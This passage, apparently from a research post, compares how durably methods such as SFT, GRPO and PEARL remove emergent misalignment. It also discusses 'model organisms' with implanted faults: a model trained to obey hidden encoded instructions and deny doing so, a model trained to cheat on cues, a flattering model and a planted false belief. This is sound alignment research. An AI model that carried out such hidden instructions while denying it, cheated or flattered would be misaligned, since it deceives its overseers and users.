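| Faulty, after training on secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Faulty, after GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Faulty, after PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Every treated model in the table relearned the fault more slowly than the original model learned it. The relearning test therefore shows no sign of suppression here, even for supervised fine-tuning, which looks fragile compared with PEARL.

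Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either. The treated models had been through safety training that the original model hadn't, and that training may have made them harder to corrupt. This added resistance could hide a leftover fault that speeds up relearning. A fair control for each method would be the original model after the same safety training. Without these controls, the table ranks the treatments by durability but can't show what remains of the fault.

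The ranking looks fairly solid. It was similar on 48 further questions, where the rate after 18,000 examples was 10.4% for supervised fine-tuning, 5.9% for GRPO and 2.0% for PEARL. It also held when the learning rate for retraining was four times lower or five times higher. The size of the rebound is less certain. Under one alternative judge, the supervised model's rate barely rose, from 12.1% before any retraining to 13.3% at the end.

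Training on the model's own answers worked better without the earlier round on Claude's text. GRPO alone started at 0.25% misaligned answers and reached 3.2% after 18,000 examples, about half the rate it reached with that round. Part of PEARL's lead also came from sampling more answers. When GRPO used 24 samples per question, the same number as PEARL, it ended at 1.5% (12 of 800 test answers), compared with 0.12% (one of 800) for PEARL.

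A smaller experiment on Qwen3-8B comes closest to filtered self-training because it includes a method labeled SFT-Self, presumably supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers. With this method, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% through 30,000 insecure-code examples, much the same as with GRPO, while the untreated comparison model leveled off at 13% to 14%. If that reading of the label is right, training on its own answers protected the model without any direct penalty for bad ones. But the misalignment was weaker and slower to return than in GPT-OSS-20B, so this was an easier test.

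Further fine-tuning on unrelated math and programming data didn't bring back emergent misalignment after any of the treatments tested. In the supervised model, it lowered the rate from 3.6% to 0.9%.

### Implanted faults that vanish by accident

After the failed GRPO run, Qwen3-4B still cheated 74.8% of the time. Training it on the 6,000 math and programming solutions, which were unrelated to the cues, cut its cheating rate to 5.2%, below the original model's 19.8%, and doubled its accuracy on ordinary questions.

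Researchers found the same fragility in 2026 while testing ways to make deceptive models confess. They had trained Llama-3.3-70B to obey instructions hidden in an encoded part of the prompt and to deny doing so. It obeyed 81% of the time and almost never admitted it. After a round of honesty training, it confessed in 59% of cases but obeyed the hidden instruction in only 8%, so most of the confessions were to something it hadn't done.

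Just 500 examples of ordinary chat also cut obedience to about 8%, so honesty training wasn't the cause. Simpler faults disappeared too, which suggests that the model hadn't just lost the difficult skill of decoding the instruction. A model trained never to write the word "smile" used it on 175 of 200 prompts after 4,000 chat examples. Another, trained to flatter, flattered on 22 of 25 questions before and none after. A false belief about a singer winning an Olympic medal lasted somewhat better, falling from 77% to 29%.

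*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites another 2026 study that reached a similar conclusion. In that study, fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data erased most implanted behaviors, and simple ones that resembled ordinary instructions lasted longest. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that harmless training also wore away good behavior that developers had installed in Qwen3-32B. The good behavior lasted longer when the developers had added a training stage before the usual fine-tuning.

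These results weaken much of the evidence from model organisms. If 500 chat examples can nearly eliminate an implanted fault, a similar reduction after filtered self-training is weak evidence that the filter caused it. The comparison runs described earlier, on unfiltered or unrelated text, are therefore essential. A fault that a commercial model absorbed during pretraining may be much harder to remove, as were the facts in Deeb and Roger's experiment.

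"Erased" may also be too strong a word. The three researchers measured how often the models still showed their implanted behavior, but they didn't retrain them on the original examples to see how fast it came back. The obedience to hidden instructions could be gone, or it could be as easy to restore as Korean was in the bilingual network that had stopped producing it.

A commenter suggested that the source of the chat data might partly explain why the false belief declined. The answers were probably quite unlike what the model would write, so fitting them would have required notable changes to its weights. Training on the model's own answers might erase less. If so, filtered self-training would be less likely than training on other people's text to remove an implanted fault by accident, and any decline in the fault could be attributed to the filter with more confidence.
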